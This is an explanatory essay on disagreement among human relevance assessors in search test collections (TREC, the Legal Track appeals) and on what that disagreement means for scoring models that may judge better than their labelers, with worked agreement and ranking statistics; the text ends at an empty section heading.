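# What Disagreement Among Relevance Assessors Implies for Judging Models That Exceed Their Labelers

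## Background: answer keys, relevance judgments and students stronger than their supervisors

A relevance judgment is an assessor's decision, usually a person's, on whether or to what extent a document answers a search request. Search researchers have collected these judgments since the 1950s and use them as answer keys, so a system scores well when it returns the documents that the assessors accepted. Assessors often disagree, so any key contains judgments that another competent assessor would have reversed. Search researchers have come to accept this, but it is a greater problem when the system under test, or a model in training, may be a better judge than the people who supplied the labels.

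In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, regrade passages that assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already graded. The scale ran from 0, for a passage unrelated to the query, to 3, for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", one passage described the widths of the stripes on the Thai flag and what the red and white stand for. The NIST assessor gave this passage a 3, while GPT-4o gave it a 0. Because Upadhyay and colleagues treated the NIST grades as gold labels, the 0 counted as a misclassification in their results. They then read the passage themselves and agreed with GPT-4o.

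A model that disagrees with an assessor gets the same score whether the assessor was right or wrong. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, state the convention that any labeler, human or model, who disagrees with the gold labels is in error. Their reason is that, in the collection they used, the person who judged the documents had also written the request and knew best what it meant. But they add that if machine labels match human labels 80% of the time, the other 20% may be the fault of the machine, the humans, or both. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), which tests computer programs as relevance judges, still follows this convention. It reports that the programs' largest error is giving a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST graded 3.

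### Test collections and pooling

The answer key in the Thai case belongs to a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents and search requests (called topics) and the relevance judgments that connect them. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, traces the method to 1953, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and a collaborator named Thorne wanted a way to compare library catalogues. Another comparison of catalogues that year went badly. Two groups searched for documents on 98 requests and made their own relevance judgments, which were quite different because the groups had interpreted the requests differently and one took a more liberal view of relevance. Cleverdon concluded that a collection needs one central set of judgments, and he applied that principle to the collections he later built at Cranfield, in England.

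Cleverdon's students could check all 1,400 documents of the second Cranfield collection against every question. Checking every document is impossible at the scale of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), the evaluation exercise that NIST has run since 1992. A standard TREC collection holds 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics (Voorhees, 2007, *TREC*). Judging a random sample would not help either, because so few documents are relevant to a given topic that the sample would contain almost none of them.

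TREC's solution is pooling. NIST sends the documents and topics to research groups, and each group runs a search system and returns a ranked list for every topic. NIST takes the top of each list, usually the first 100 documents, and merges these into one pool per topic. An assessor reads everything in the pool, in an order that doesn't reveal how the systems ranked each document. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

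This works to the extent that search systems together rank most of the relevant documents near the top. In support, Soboroff (2024) reports in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that in the eighth TREC, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document, against 3 for each non-relevant one. But the assumption can fail. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too Many Relevants*, describe a much larger collection from 2021 for which the judging budget ran out before the assessors had seen an adequate sample of the relevant documents. Many relevant documents probably remain unjudged there, and a system that finds one gets no credit for it.

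Usually one assessor judges the whole pool for a topic, and TREC tries to assign the person who wrote the topic. In the classic TREC collections, a topic has a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative explaining what counts as relevant. NIST's *Data* (2000) gives the working definition: a document is relevant if you would use any information from it, however little, in a report on the subject. Some newer collections differ. The one with the Thai query has four grades instead of two, and its topics are bare queries without a narrative, so the assessor has to decide what the searcher wanted.

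The field knew from the start that assessors disagree, but relying on a single assessor saves money, as Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) note in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, and several studies have supported the practice. Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, takes it as known that individual assessments vary widely and requires only that a test collection rank systems reliably. Once the judgments exist, anyone can score a new system against them in minutes and compare the result with published ones. Producing the judgments takes much longer. Soboroff estimates that one TREC task usually takes six contractors two to four weeks.

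### Measures of performance and agreement

One small table is enough to explain most of the measures. It shows how two assessors, A and B, judged the same 50 documents, with counts from a worked example in lecture slides by Magdy (2024).

| | A: relevant | A: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **B: relevant** | 20 | 5 |
| **B: not relevant** | 10 | 15 |

Precision and recall compare a system's output with a key. Suppose A's judgments are the key and the 25 documents that B accepted are the system's output. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant according to the key, here 20/25 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the key's relevant documents that the system returned, here 20/30 = 0.67. If B's judgments become the key instead, the two values change places, regardless of which assessor read the documents more carefully. Soboroff makes the same observation about search evaluation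 in general, noting that one could declare a system's output to be the truth and measure the "effectiveness" of the assessor.

Overlap is symmetric between the two assessors. It is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant: 20/(20 + 5 + 10) = 0.57.

Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement, which is (20 + 15)/50 = 0.70 in the table, and corrects it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

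kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A accepts 60% of the documents and B accepts 50%. If both had accepted documents at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement. As a rule of thumb, the textbook section *Assessing relevance* treats values above 0.8 as good, values from 0.67 to 0.8 as fair, and lower values as a dubious basis for an evaluation.

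Kappa and overlap can give quite different impressions of how well the same two people agree. Suppose A and B also judge 950 documents that are plainly off topic, and both reject all of them. Raw agreement rises to 98.5% and kappa to 0.72, while overlap stays at 0.57. Agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many easy rejections each study included.

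Search systems return ranked lists, so evaluators also need measures that take order into account. Average precision, common in older TREC work, takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for each relevant document the system missed, and averages the results. If a topic has five relevant documents and a list has three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 5, the list scores (1 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.45. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these scores over all topics. For graded judgments, the usual measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It gives credit for each document's grade, with less credit further down the list, and divides the total by that of the best possible order. nDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.

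Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same systems, such as those produced by two answer keys. It takes the number of pairs of systems both orderings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If one key ranks four systems W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, W, Y, Z, five of the six pairs match and one conflicts, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

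Kappa measures agreement on individual documents, while tau measures agreement on the ranking of whole systems, so kappa can be low even when tau is high. On the collection with the Thai query, Upadhyay and colleagues found a kappa of 0.36 between GPT-4o and the NIST assessors on the four-grade scale. But when they ranked 36 search systems by nDCG@10, once with GPT-4o's judgments and once with the assessors', tau was 0.89, so about 34 of the 630 pairs of systems changed order.

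### Weak supervisors and strong students

Labels are also used to train models. The person or model that provides the labels is the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the student. In most machine learning, the supervisor knows the task better than the student does. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) examined the opposite case. They expected that people would one day have to supervise models whose work they could not fully evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. They wanted to run a similar experiment right away, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps.

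1. They train a small model on gold labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a much larger model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train the same larger model on gold labels instead. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its teaching.

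They test all three models against gold labels and summarize the scores as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling score − supervisor score)

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 82% and the strong ceiling 90%, then PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

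Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it is not obvious that PGR should ever rise above 0. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a large model may already understand the task well from its earlier training on text, so that the weak labels need only indicate which task is wanted. In their experiments, students did regularly outperform their supervisors, a result Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization.

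### Correction and drift

To outperform its supervisor, a student must sometimes give a different label, for instance when the supervisor has made a mistake. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), human judges decided whether a passage supported a sentence that cited it. Some judges answered "no support" because they had not read carefully, although the passage stated the point directly in its middle or at its end. A student that answers "full support" in such a case makes a correction, which is a departure from the supervisor's label that is right by the standard the supervisor meant to apply.

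A student may also disagree with the label because the student is wrong. Soboroff cites a study by Alaofi and colleagues in which language models seemed inclined to call irrelevant passages relevant when they contained words from the query.

A student can also depart from its supervisor's labels when neither has misread anything. Parry and colleagues asked two annotators to judge passages for the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what the future might bring. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types of dysarthria associated with cerebral palsy, and so rejected nearly every passage. Both needs are legitimate. A student that judges for the sibling while its supervisor judges for the medical reader will contradict many of the supervisor's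 labels without correcting any mistakes.

Here, a departure counts as drift if it is wrong by the supervisor's standard or if it comes from applying a different standard. The different standard may be sensible, and some searchers may even prefer it, but the student has stopped doing the task the supervisor set.

Single cases can be hard to classify. GPT-4o's instructions in the Thai flag study included a sentence, absent from the NIST scale, that reserved the top grade for passages that refer only and entirely to the topic. The instructions also asked it to weigh how trustworthy the passage was. A description of a flag hardly deserves a 3 under either set of rules, so "correction" seems the better word for that verdict. At other grades, the added wording could have produced disagreements even if no assessor made a mistake. There is also no known base rate to fall back on, since *Assessor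 disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) describes it as unknown how much disagreement comes from inattention, different conceptions of relevance, or different thresholds.

Agreement with the supervisor cannot separate correction from drift. Take 1,000 yes-or-no items, of which the supervisor labels 800 correctly by its own standard. One student departs from the supervisor on 100 items, all of them among the 200 mistakes, and ends with 900 correct. Another student departs on 100 items that the supervisor had right, and ends with 700. Both agree with the supervisor 90% of the time. In general, if *c* departures are right by the supervisor's standard and *d* are wrong by it, out of *n* items, then

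agreement = 1 − (*c* + *d*)/*n*

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + (*c* − *d*)/*n*

Agreement depends on the sum of *c* and *d*, while accuracy depends on their difference. Kappa and overlap have the same limitation because they use only the counts of matching and conflicting labels. In this example, a student could reach perfect agreement only by copying all 200 mistakes.

Higher agreement after more training is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, the share of top-grade passages that the program judges scored 0 fell from more than a quarter to less than 9% when they had some of the assessors' labels. The paper's likely explanation is that the labels revealed which evidence the assessors accepted for that grade. The programs may have become better at recognizing relevant passages or at predicting these particular assessors, and the drop doesn't show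 which.

Finding *c* and *d* separately requires judgments of the disputed items from a source other than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues used their gold labels for this, but they point out that no such labels will exist for tasks on which people cannot evaluate a model's work. In a search collection, the gold labels for each topic are themselves one assessor's judgments, including the 3 for the Thai flag.

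## How much expert assessors disagree, and whether they err or differ in opinion

To find out how much an answer key depends on the choice of assessor, search researchers have had several people judge the same documents.

### How often assessors agree

The 1953 disagreement between the two groups comparing library catalogues was unplanned, but later studies set out to measure disagreement. Parry and colleagues list the overlap in three of them: 0.30 for Lesk and Salton (1968), 0.49 for Burgin (1992) and 0.36 for Voorhees.

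The Voorhees study became the model for later ones. It used the topics of TREC-4, held in 1995. Each topic had a primary assessor, who had usually written it, and two secondary assessors. Fourteen people took part, according to NIST. For each topic, the secondary assessors received up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had judged relevant and another 200 that the primary had rejected, and they judged each one relevant or not. Overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.42 to 0.49.

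A NIST lecture slide, *Cranfield Tradition*, reports a similar result as precision and recall. One assessor's choices, scored against another's, have about 65% precision at 65% recall. This corresponds to an overlap of about 0.48, since two assessors who each accept 100 documents and have 65 in common accept 135 between them, and 65/135 = 0.48.

Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)* summarizes the TREC-4 rejudging in a way that sounds much more favorable. It reports that all three judges agreed on about 72% of the documents, with 88% agreement "between the initial judge and either one of the two additional judges". Harman calls this remarkably high and thinks the topics were unusually free of ambiguity. NIST had picked them from about 150 one-sentence requests and dropped those that seemed ambiguous.

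The 88% makes sense as the share of documents on which at least one of the other two judges agreed with the initial judge. It can't be the agreement within each pair. If the initial judge had differed from each of the others on only 12% of the documents, at most 24% would have been in dispute, and all three would have agreed on at least 76%, but they agreed on only 72%. Under the first reading, exactly one of the two agreed with the initial judge on 16% of the documents, so the initial judge's average agreement with a single other judge was 72% + 8% = 80%. A smaller check after TREC-2, with one second assessor, also gave about 80%.

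Assessors can agree on 80% of documents and still have an overlap below 0.5. TREC-4 topics had an average of 115 relevant documents in the main task. With 200 rejected documents added, 80% agreement leaves 63 of the 315 in dispute. If the primary assessor had accepted all 63 and the secondary assessor rejected them, the overlap is 52/115 = 0.45. If the primary assessor had accepted only half of the 63, the overlap is about 0.57. This calculation is rough because topics varied a lot in size, but it suggests that the secondary assessors mostly disputed documents that the primary assessor had accepted.

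The same pattern appears in TREC's Legal Track, which deals with finding documents for lawsuits. OrcaTec (2009), a blog, reports that new assessors re-judged ten accepted and ten rejected documents from each topic the track had reused. They accepted 58% of the previously accepted documents and 18% of the previously rejected ones. OrcaTec considers the sample fairly small.

Although 18% is the lower rate, it can reduce overlap more in a full collection, where rejected documents far outnumber accepted ones. In the balanced sample, the two rates imply an overlap of 5.8/11.8 = 0.49. If the first assessor had instead accepted 100 documents and rejected 1,000, and the rates had stayed the same, the second assessor would have accepted 58 of the accepted documents and 180 of the rejected ones, and the overlap would have fallen to 58/280 = 0.21. The rate among rejected documents might well be lower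 in practice, since a full pool contains many that are plainly off topic. Still, overlap depends on how the researchers chose the documents as well as on who judged them.

Parry and colleagues repeated the Voorhees experiment on the passages of the 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection, which has 43 topics, four relevance grades and no narratives. They recruited eight retrieval academics and assigned two to each topic. These annotators regraded every passage that the NIST assessor had considered at least related to the query, along with a sample of the rejected ones. Each person graded 1,125 passages on average. They knew someone had judged the passages before but did not see the grades. The ranges below cover the four pairs of annotators.

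| | NIST assessor and both new annotators | The two new annotators only |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, relevant or not | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa, relevant or not | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| Overlap, four grades | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Cohen's kappa, four grades | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.27 |

The first row looks close to the 1990s results, and Parry and colleagues read it as a match. However, they define overlap as common judgments divided by all judgments, which, taken literally, also counts shared rejections, so the match may be partly accidental. The four-grade overlaps in the first column are also doubtful, because they are identical to the kappas for all four pairs of annotators, probably by mistake. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more judges, is a safer guide to the effect of the grades. It was 0.31 to 0.44 when judges only had to separate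 relevant from not relevant, and 0.17 to 0.28 on the four-grade scale.

The new annotators agreed more with each other than with the NIST assessor. Part of the gap in overlap arises because three people coincide less often than two, but kappa shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Parry and colleagues suspect that the annotation setting raised agreement. All eight annotators came from the same profession and worked from the same instructions. High agreement between two labelers may therefore reflect what they have in common, and doesn't show that either judges relevance much as the assessor who wrote the key did.

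In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues gathered topics from people with real information needs and had others judge the same documents. The primary and secondary assessors agreed well, so low agreement isn't inevitable.

### Why assessors disagree

Cataloguers describe what a document is about, but searching, as Saracevic stresses, is about relevance, which depends on what somebody wants to know. The query alone may not make that clear. In a pilot study by Parry and colleagues, the annotators had trouble with the query "dog day afternoon meaning" because the searcher could have meant the phrase or the film of that name. On a query about dysarthria, the two annotators imagined different readers, and their agreement was hardly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.06).

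A narrative can prevent some of these disagreements. Harman reproduces a TREC-3 topic about federal financing of Amtrak, the US passenger railroad. According to its narrative, documents comparing Amtrak's subsidies with those for air and bus transport are also relevant. Without that sentence, careful assessors could easily have disagreed about such documents. TREC-4 removed the narratives, and the average topic shrank from 119 words to 16. Search results became worse even for teams that wrote their queries by hand, and Harman thought people might need the narrative to understand what the user wanted.

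Parry and colleagues tried to measure how much a narrative helps annotators agree. They took three queries, one difficult (low agreement), one median and one easy (high agreement), and gave half of the annotators one narrative and the other half another. Among annotators with the same narrative, kappa was 24% higher on the median query than on the difficult one in one group, and 46% higher in the other. From the median to the easy query, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other. Parry and colleagues conclude that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but that the wording of the query is probably the largest source of disagreement whatever the narrative. The evidence for both conclusions is thin, because there were only three queries and the percentages compare different queries, so they don't show how much a narrative improved agreement on any one query.

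Assessors can also agree on what a request means but set different thresholds for relevance. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to Paris, and they had similar requirements for the top grades. One also gave partial credit for passages on the cost of the trip, while the other required at least a statement of where the airport lies relative to Paris. They disagreed mainly about the lower grades, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.08.

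A scale with more grades requires assessors to draw more distinctions. In the pilot study, annotators were unsure what separates a relevant passage from a highly relevant one. The NIST assessors had given the second-highest grade to 31% of the passages and the highest to 1.5%. The new annotators gave them to 11% and 12%, though the two sets of passages were not identical. In the main study, the new annotators often gave a passage a lower grade than NIST had.

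Some disputes concern whether a passage must name its subject, which no written rule covered. In nine cases, a new annotator gave the top grade to a passage that NIST had graded 0, and some of these passages never name their subject. A passage retrieved for "do goldfish grow" might refer to the fish only as "it" or "they". A reader who knows the query can work out that the passage is about goldfish. Some annotators gave such passages credit, while others held that a passage has to make sense by itself.

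Assessors' knowledge also affects how much they agree. Annotators from outside the United States found some topics about the country difficult, and Parry and colleagues saw lower agreement on queries in law and medicine. Al Harbi's 2016 thesis on secondary assessors lists causes of variation including unfamiliarity with the topic, misunderstanding of the request, document length, and the absence of expected keywords. To test whether judges are interchangeable, Bailey and colleagues (2008) compared people who had written the topics, task experts who had not, and people with neither qualification. They found low agreement among the three groups.

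Paid online workers are further removed from the person with the information need. *Mix and Match* (2018) treats them as more variable in quality than trusted in-house assessors, and examines how agreement depends on the topic, the relevance category and the document's position in the systems' rankings. It proposes dividing the documents between the two groups, which produced encouraging results on two TREC collections. If a worker and an in-house assessor disagree, though, calling the in-house assessor "trusted" doesn't establish which of them read the document correctly.

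Finally, assessors get tired and miss things. The TREC-4 pools contained an average of 1,711 documents per topic, of which 130 were relevant. Someone reading that many documents may skim, and a borderline document may look better after a long run of useless ones. Voorhees's lecture slides for NIST describe relevance as highly subjective and add that even the same assessor's judgments vary over time. Duplicate documents provide a strict test of this, because when one assessor labels two copies of the same text for the same topic, neither the text nor the request can explain a difference. Search researchers have found duplicates with conflicting labels in test collections.

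Assessors who disagree because they imagined different searchers have produced legitimate alternative answer keys, but an assessor who overlooked a paragraph has made a mistake in the key.

### The Tall T's game

Some lawyers have argued that document review cannot have a gold standard, because reviewers disagree so much that the right answer must be a matter of opinion. Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, set out to test this claim in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012). They began with a game in which opinion plays no part.

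The game shows 25 T-shaped figures, and the player has to pick those that are taller than they are wide without using a ruler. Height and width differ by more than 5% in every figure, so measuring would give the correct answer each time. The eleven players, who were well-known lawyers and judges in electronic evidence plus a professor, gave nine different answers. Agreement between pairs of players ranged from 12% to 100%.

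For comparison, Grossman and Cormack cite two studies of real document reviews. Barnett and Godjevac found that seven separate reviews of the same documents agreed with each other on 66% to 85% of them. Roitblat and colleagues found 70% to 76% agreement among three reviews. Disagreement between reviewers cannot by itself show that relevance is a matter of opinion, any more than the players' disagreement shows that the height of a T is.

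High agreement, like low agreement, doesn't show whether assessors are right. Nine of the 25 figures are taller than they are wide. Players C and F picked no figures, so they agreed perfectly but missed all nine, for an accuracy of 64%. The best player, K, reached 96%. If C's answers had been the answer key, F would have scored 100% and K only 68%.

Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that the game is meant only to show that people can disagree widely about something with a definite answer, not that judging documents is like judging the height of letters. Whether documents have definite answers too is a separate question, and judgments about them can't be checked with a ruler. The closest substitute Grossman and Cormack had was a set of written rules and a senior lawyer to apply them.

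### Appeals in the TREC 2009 Legal Track

The rules and the lawyer came from the 2009 Legal Track, which simulated the stage of a lawsuit in which one side must hand over every document that the other side's request covers. Lawyers call such documents "responsive", roughly their term for relevant. The track used seven mock requests, on subjects including complex commodity deals, the destruction of documents, and fantasy football. TREC built the answer key for each request in several steps.

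1. A senior lawyer who knew the subject, called the Topic Authority, wrote guidelines on what counted as responsive.
2. The participating teams searched the collection and submitted the documents that they considered responsive.
3. Law students and contract attorneys reviewed a sample of about 7,000 documents per request and coded each as responsive or not. The sample favored documents on which the teams had contradicted one another.
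4. The teams saw these first-pass codes and could appeal any that they disagreed with.
5. The senior lawyer ruled on every appeal. The final key consisted of these rulings, plus the first-pass codes that nobody had appealed.

Grossman and Cormack report that the first-pass reviewers assessed 49,285 documents and that the teams appealed 2,976 of the codes. The senior lawyers reversed 2,652 of these, or 89%.

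In Grossman and Cormack's breakdown by request, which totals 47,299 documents, the senior lawyers overturned 28.8% of the responsive codes but only 2.6% of the non-responsive codes. There were far more non-responsive codes, so the numbers of reversals are closer, at 1,552 and 1,100. The first-pass codes match the final key on 94% of the documents. Of the documents marked responsive in either the first pass or the final key, 3,834/6,486 = 0.59 were marked responsive in both. Both figures make the first-pass reviewers look better than an independent second review might have, because every code that nobody appealed passed into the final key unchanged.

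The rate at which the senior lawyer overturned responsive codes also varied by request. It was 2.5% for fantasy football, 54% for energy schedules and bids, and 60% for the commodity deals known as prepay transactions. Technical difficulty alone does not seem to explain the variation. Grossman and Cormack had earlier singled out fantasy football and the destruction of documents as the least technical requests, yet the senior lawyer overturned 48% of the responsive codes on document destruction.

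### Error or opinion

A reversal might reflect only a reasonable difference of opinion, so Grossman and Cormack read a sample of the reversed documents themselves. For each request, they took 50 documents that the senior lawyer had changed to responsive and 50 changed to non-responsive, or all of them if there were fewer than 50 in either group, for a total of a little over 600. One of the two researchers checked each document against the request and the written guidelines and judged it responsive, non-responsive, or arguable, meaning that informed and reasonable people might disagree.

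Some cases were easy. In two of them, the first-pass reviewer had accepted an email as relevant and the senior lawyer had reversed the decision. One email used "rip it to shreds" figuratively, so it had nothing to do with shredding documents. The other was about baseball, and the guidelines for the football request excluded documents that dealt only with other sports. A third case was arguable. The email discussed deleting redundant copies of lists of credit approvals, and neither the request nor the guidelines made clear whether deleting a spare copy counts as destroying a document.

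Grossman and Cormack had expected most of the disputed documents to be arguable, and were surprised by the result.

| Senior lawyer changed the code to | Senior lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Non-responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first column are 84% to 91% and 85% to 92%. Each request contributed about equally to these averages, although some had far more reversals than others. Weighting requests by their number of reversals changes the two figures to about 90% and 86%. It also raises the senior lawyers' clear errors in the second row to about 10%, mainly because the request on energy schedules and bids accounted for more than half of those reversals and had an error rate of 14%.

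Grossman and Cormack conclude that human error caused the vast majority of the disagreements. The numbers support this for the disagreements they examined, and also show that the senior lawyers sometimes replaced a correct code with a wrong one.

One weakness of the study is that both researchers were insiders. Both were coordinators of the Legal Track, Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request on the destruction of documents, and Cormack had participated in the 2009 exercise. They acknowledge that they were not independent, and they published the documents so that others could check their verdicts. Their main reading doesn't appear to have been blind either. They knew that the senior lawyer had overruled the first reviewer on every document in the sample, which could have inclined them toward the senior lawyer's answer.

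The way documents were selected may have raised or lowered the share that were arguable. Grossman and Cormack point out that each step favored controversial documents, from the teams' contradictory submissions to the appeals and reversals, which makes it more striking that so few were arguable. But a team has more reason to appeal a plain mistake than a close call, so the appeals may have collected the clearest errors and left out borderline cases. The sample also omitted the 324 appeals that failed. Grossman and Cormack estimate that only about 0.45% of all assessed documents were arguable, but this includes only the arguable documents among the successful appeals. They say a more extensive study would be needed to count the others.

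A small follow-up test measured the senior lawyer's own consistency. Cormack had reviewed the sample for Grossman's request and clearly disagreed with one of her rulings and found nine others arguable. Grossman then judged these ten documents again, in random order and without seeing the earlier codes. This time she could also answer "arguable". She repeated her original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable.

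Five out of ten is a poor result, but Cormack had picked these documents because he doubted the rulings on them. The other rulings in his sample, about 90, had seemed clearly right to him, so the test doesn't mean that half of all Grossman's rulings were unstable. All three reversals, including the one on the email about redundant copies, went from non-responsive to responsive, which restored the first-pass reviewer's code. Of the five documents she had originally ruled responsive, Grossman confirmed four. With so few documents this could be chance, but she seems to have applied a somewhat more generous threshold the second time.

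### Why the two literatures reach different answers

The 2012 and 2025 studies seem to contradict each other. Grossman and Cormack attribute most disagreement to mistakes, while Parry and colleagues attribute much of it to differing interpretations of the query. Part of the explanation is that it is much easier to show that an assessor has broken a rule if the rule is in writing. The Legal Track's guidelines were detailed enough to specify that jokes about football counted only if they mentioned a specific player, team or game. The assessors and annotators of the Deep Learning collection had only a query of a few words.

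Even the football guidelines left some cases open. One email contained a whimsical remark about television coverage of football. Grossman and Cormack could not decide whether the remark was a joke or referred to a specific game, and they called the case arguable.

The two studies also looked for different things. Parry and colleagues start from the premise that one expert's grades are as plausible as another's, which makes a careless grade one more opinion. They did not try to count the mistakes in either set of judgments. Their evidence for differing intents comes from a close reading of a few queries, so it shows that such differences occur, but not how many of the disputes they explain. Grossman and Cormack did report a proportion, but it applies to appealed codes under detailed guidelines, and we should not expect it to hold for bare queries. The Thai flag passage shows that plain mistakes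 occur with bare queries too.

A written standard therefore makes it much easier to tell whether a model that departs from its labels is correcting them. Suppose a student model trained on the first-pass codes rejects the baseball email that a reviewer had accepted. Anyone can confirm from the guidelines that this is a correction. The dysarthria query came with no guidelines, so only the annotator could say which reader the grades were meant for, and Grossman's second look at her own rulings suggests that the annotator's answer might change.

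## What disagreement does to scores and rankings

An answer key may contain mistakes, or reflect one person's reading of a vague query, and still show correctly which of two search systems is better. Test collections exist mainly for such comparisons, so search researchers have paid most attention to whether a different assessor's judgments would change how the systems rank.

### Voorhees's mixed answer keys

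Voorhees tested this on the TREC-4 topics. For each topic, a primary assessor and two secondary assessors had judged the same documents. She mixed assessors across topics, which gave her many more new answer keys than the two she would have got by replacing every primary assessor with a secondary one.

1. For each of 48 topics, choose one of the three assessors at random and take that person's judgments. (The study dropped a 49th topic because one secondary assessor found nothing relevant to it.)
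2. Combine the 48 sets of judgments into one key. There are 3^48 possible keys, about 8 × 10^22, and TREC might have ended up with any of them if it had assigned its assessors differently.
3. Repeat the draw many times. A class blog's discussion of the study, *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), puts the sample at 100,000 keys.
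4. Score all 33 search systems against every key, using MAP, and rank them.
5. Compare the rankings with Kendall's tau, and count how often each pair of systems changes places.

Parry and colleagues express the count in step 5 as a swap probability. If system X beats system Y under 90,000 of the 100,000 keys and loses under the other 10,000, the swap probability is 0.1. The maximum is 0.5, when each system wins under half of the keys.

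*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports a mean tau of 0.938 between Voorhees's rankings. Tau equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008, *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*). A tau of 0.938 therefore means that 96.9% of pairs kept their order and 3.1% were reversed, or about 16 of the 528 pairs that 33 systems can form. Parry and colleagues list a lower tau for the same study, 0.890, which means 5.5% of pairs were reversed. Voorhees also used a second collection, from TREC-6, which may explain the difference.

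Other tasks gave similar results. For the question-answering systems in TREC-8, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.963 between system rankings produced with different keys, each of which relied on one judge per question. Settling the judges' disagreements had little effect on the order of the systems. The mean tau between rankings from these single-judge keys and the ranking from the adjudicated key was 0.956.

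The TREC-4 result is somewhat less impressive because even a poor answer key can partly reproduce the ranking of systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites a 2001 experiment in which Soboroff and colleagues assigned relevance at random, and the resulting ranking still correlated moderately with the one from human judgments.

The secondary assessors also judged only a sample of the documents, 91% of those the primary assessor had accepted and 14% of those the primary had rejected. The remaining documents stayed in every evaluation, presumably with their original labels, so all the answer keys shared many labels. When *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* extrapolates to the full pool, overlap with the primary assessor falls from 0.42 and 0.49 to about 0.30 and 0.35. Three complete sets of judgments would probably have differed more than the sets Voorhees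 had available to mix.

### Why the order holds while the scores move

A simple model helps to explain the result. Suppose a system's score on a topic is the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the system + effect of the assessor on all systems + remainder

The second part covers effects that change every system's score by a similar amount, such as those of a strict assessor who accepts few documents. This part cancels when one system's score is subtracted from another's. The remainder covers cases in which an assessor's choices happen to suit one system better than another. It doesn't cancel within a topic, but it tends to average out over many topics.

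Suppose the remainders give the gap between two systems a standard deviation of 0.10 on a single topic. Averaging over 48 topics reduces this to 0.10/√48 = 0.014. Assuming a normal distribution, a randomly drawn key would reverse the two systems less than once in a thousand draws if the true gap is 0.05, but about a quarter of the time if it is 0.01.

When an assessor affects all systems alike, the effect cancels in comparisons between systems but still changes their scores. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the new annotators often gave lower grades than NIST had, and nDCG@10 generally fell. A system's score therefore depends much more on the choice of assessor than whether it beats another system does.

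Averaging over topics cancels assessors' errors only if those errors are unrelated from topic to topic. If an assessor's mistakes consistently favor one kind of system, more topics won't remove the advantage. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that the chance that assessors disagree about a document depends strongly on how highly the search systems ranked it. The paper simulated alternative assessors by reversing judgments, first at a fixed rate and then at a rate that depended on the document's rank. The rank-based simulation predicted absolute scores much better, but its rankings of systems were less stable. The paper's tentative explanation is that similar systems, which rank the same documents highly, reinforce one another.

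### The 2025 replication and its exception

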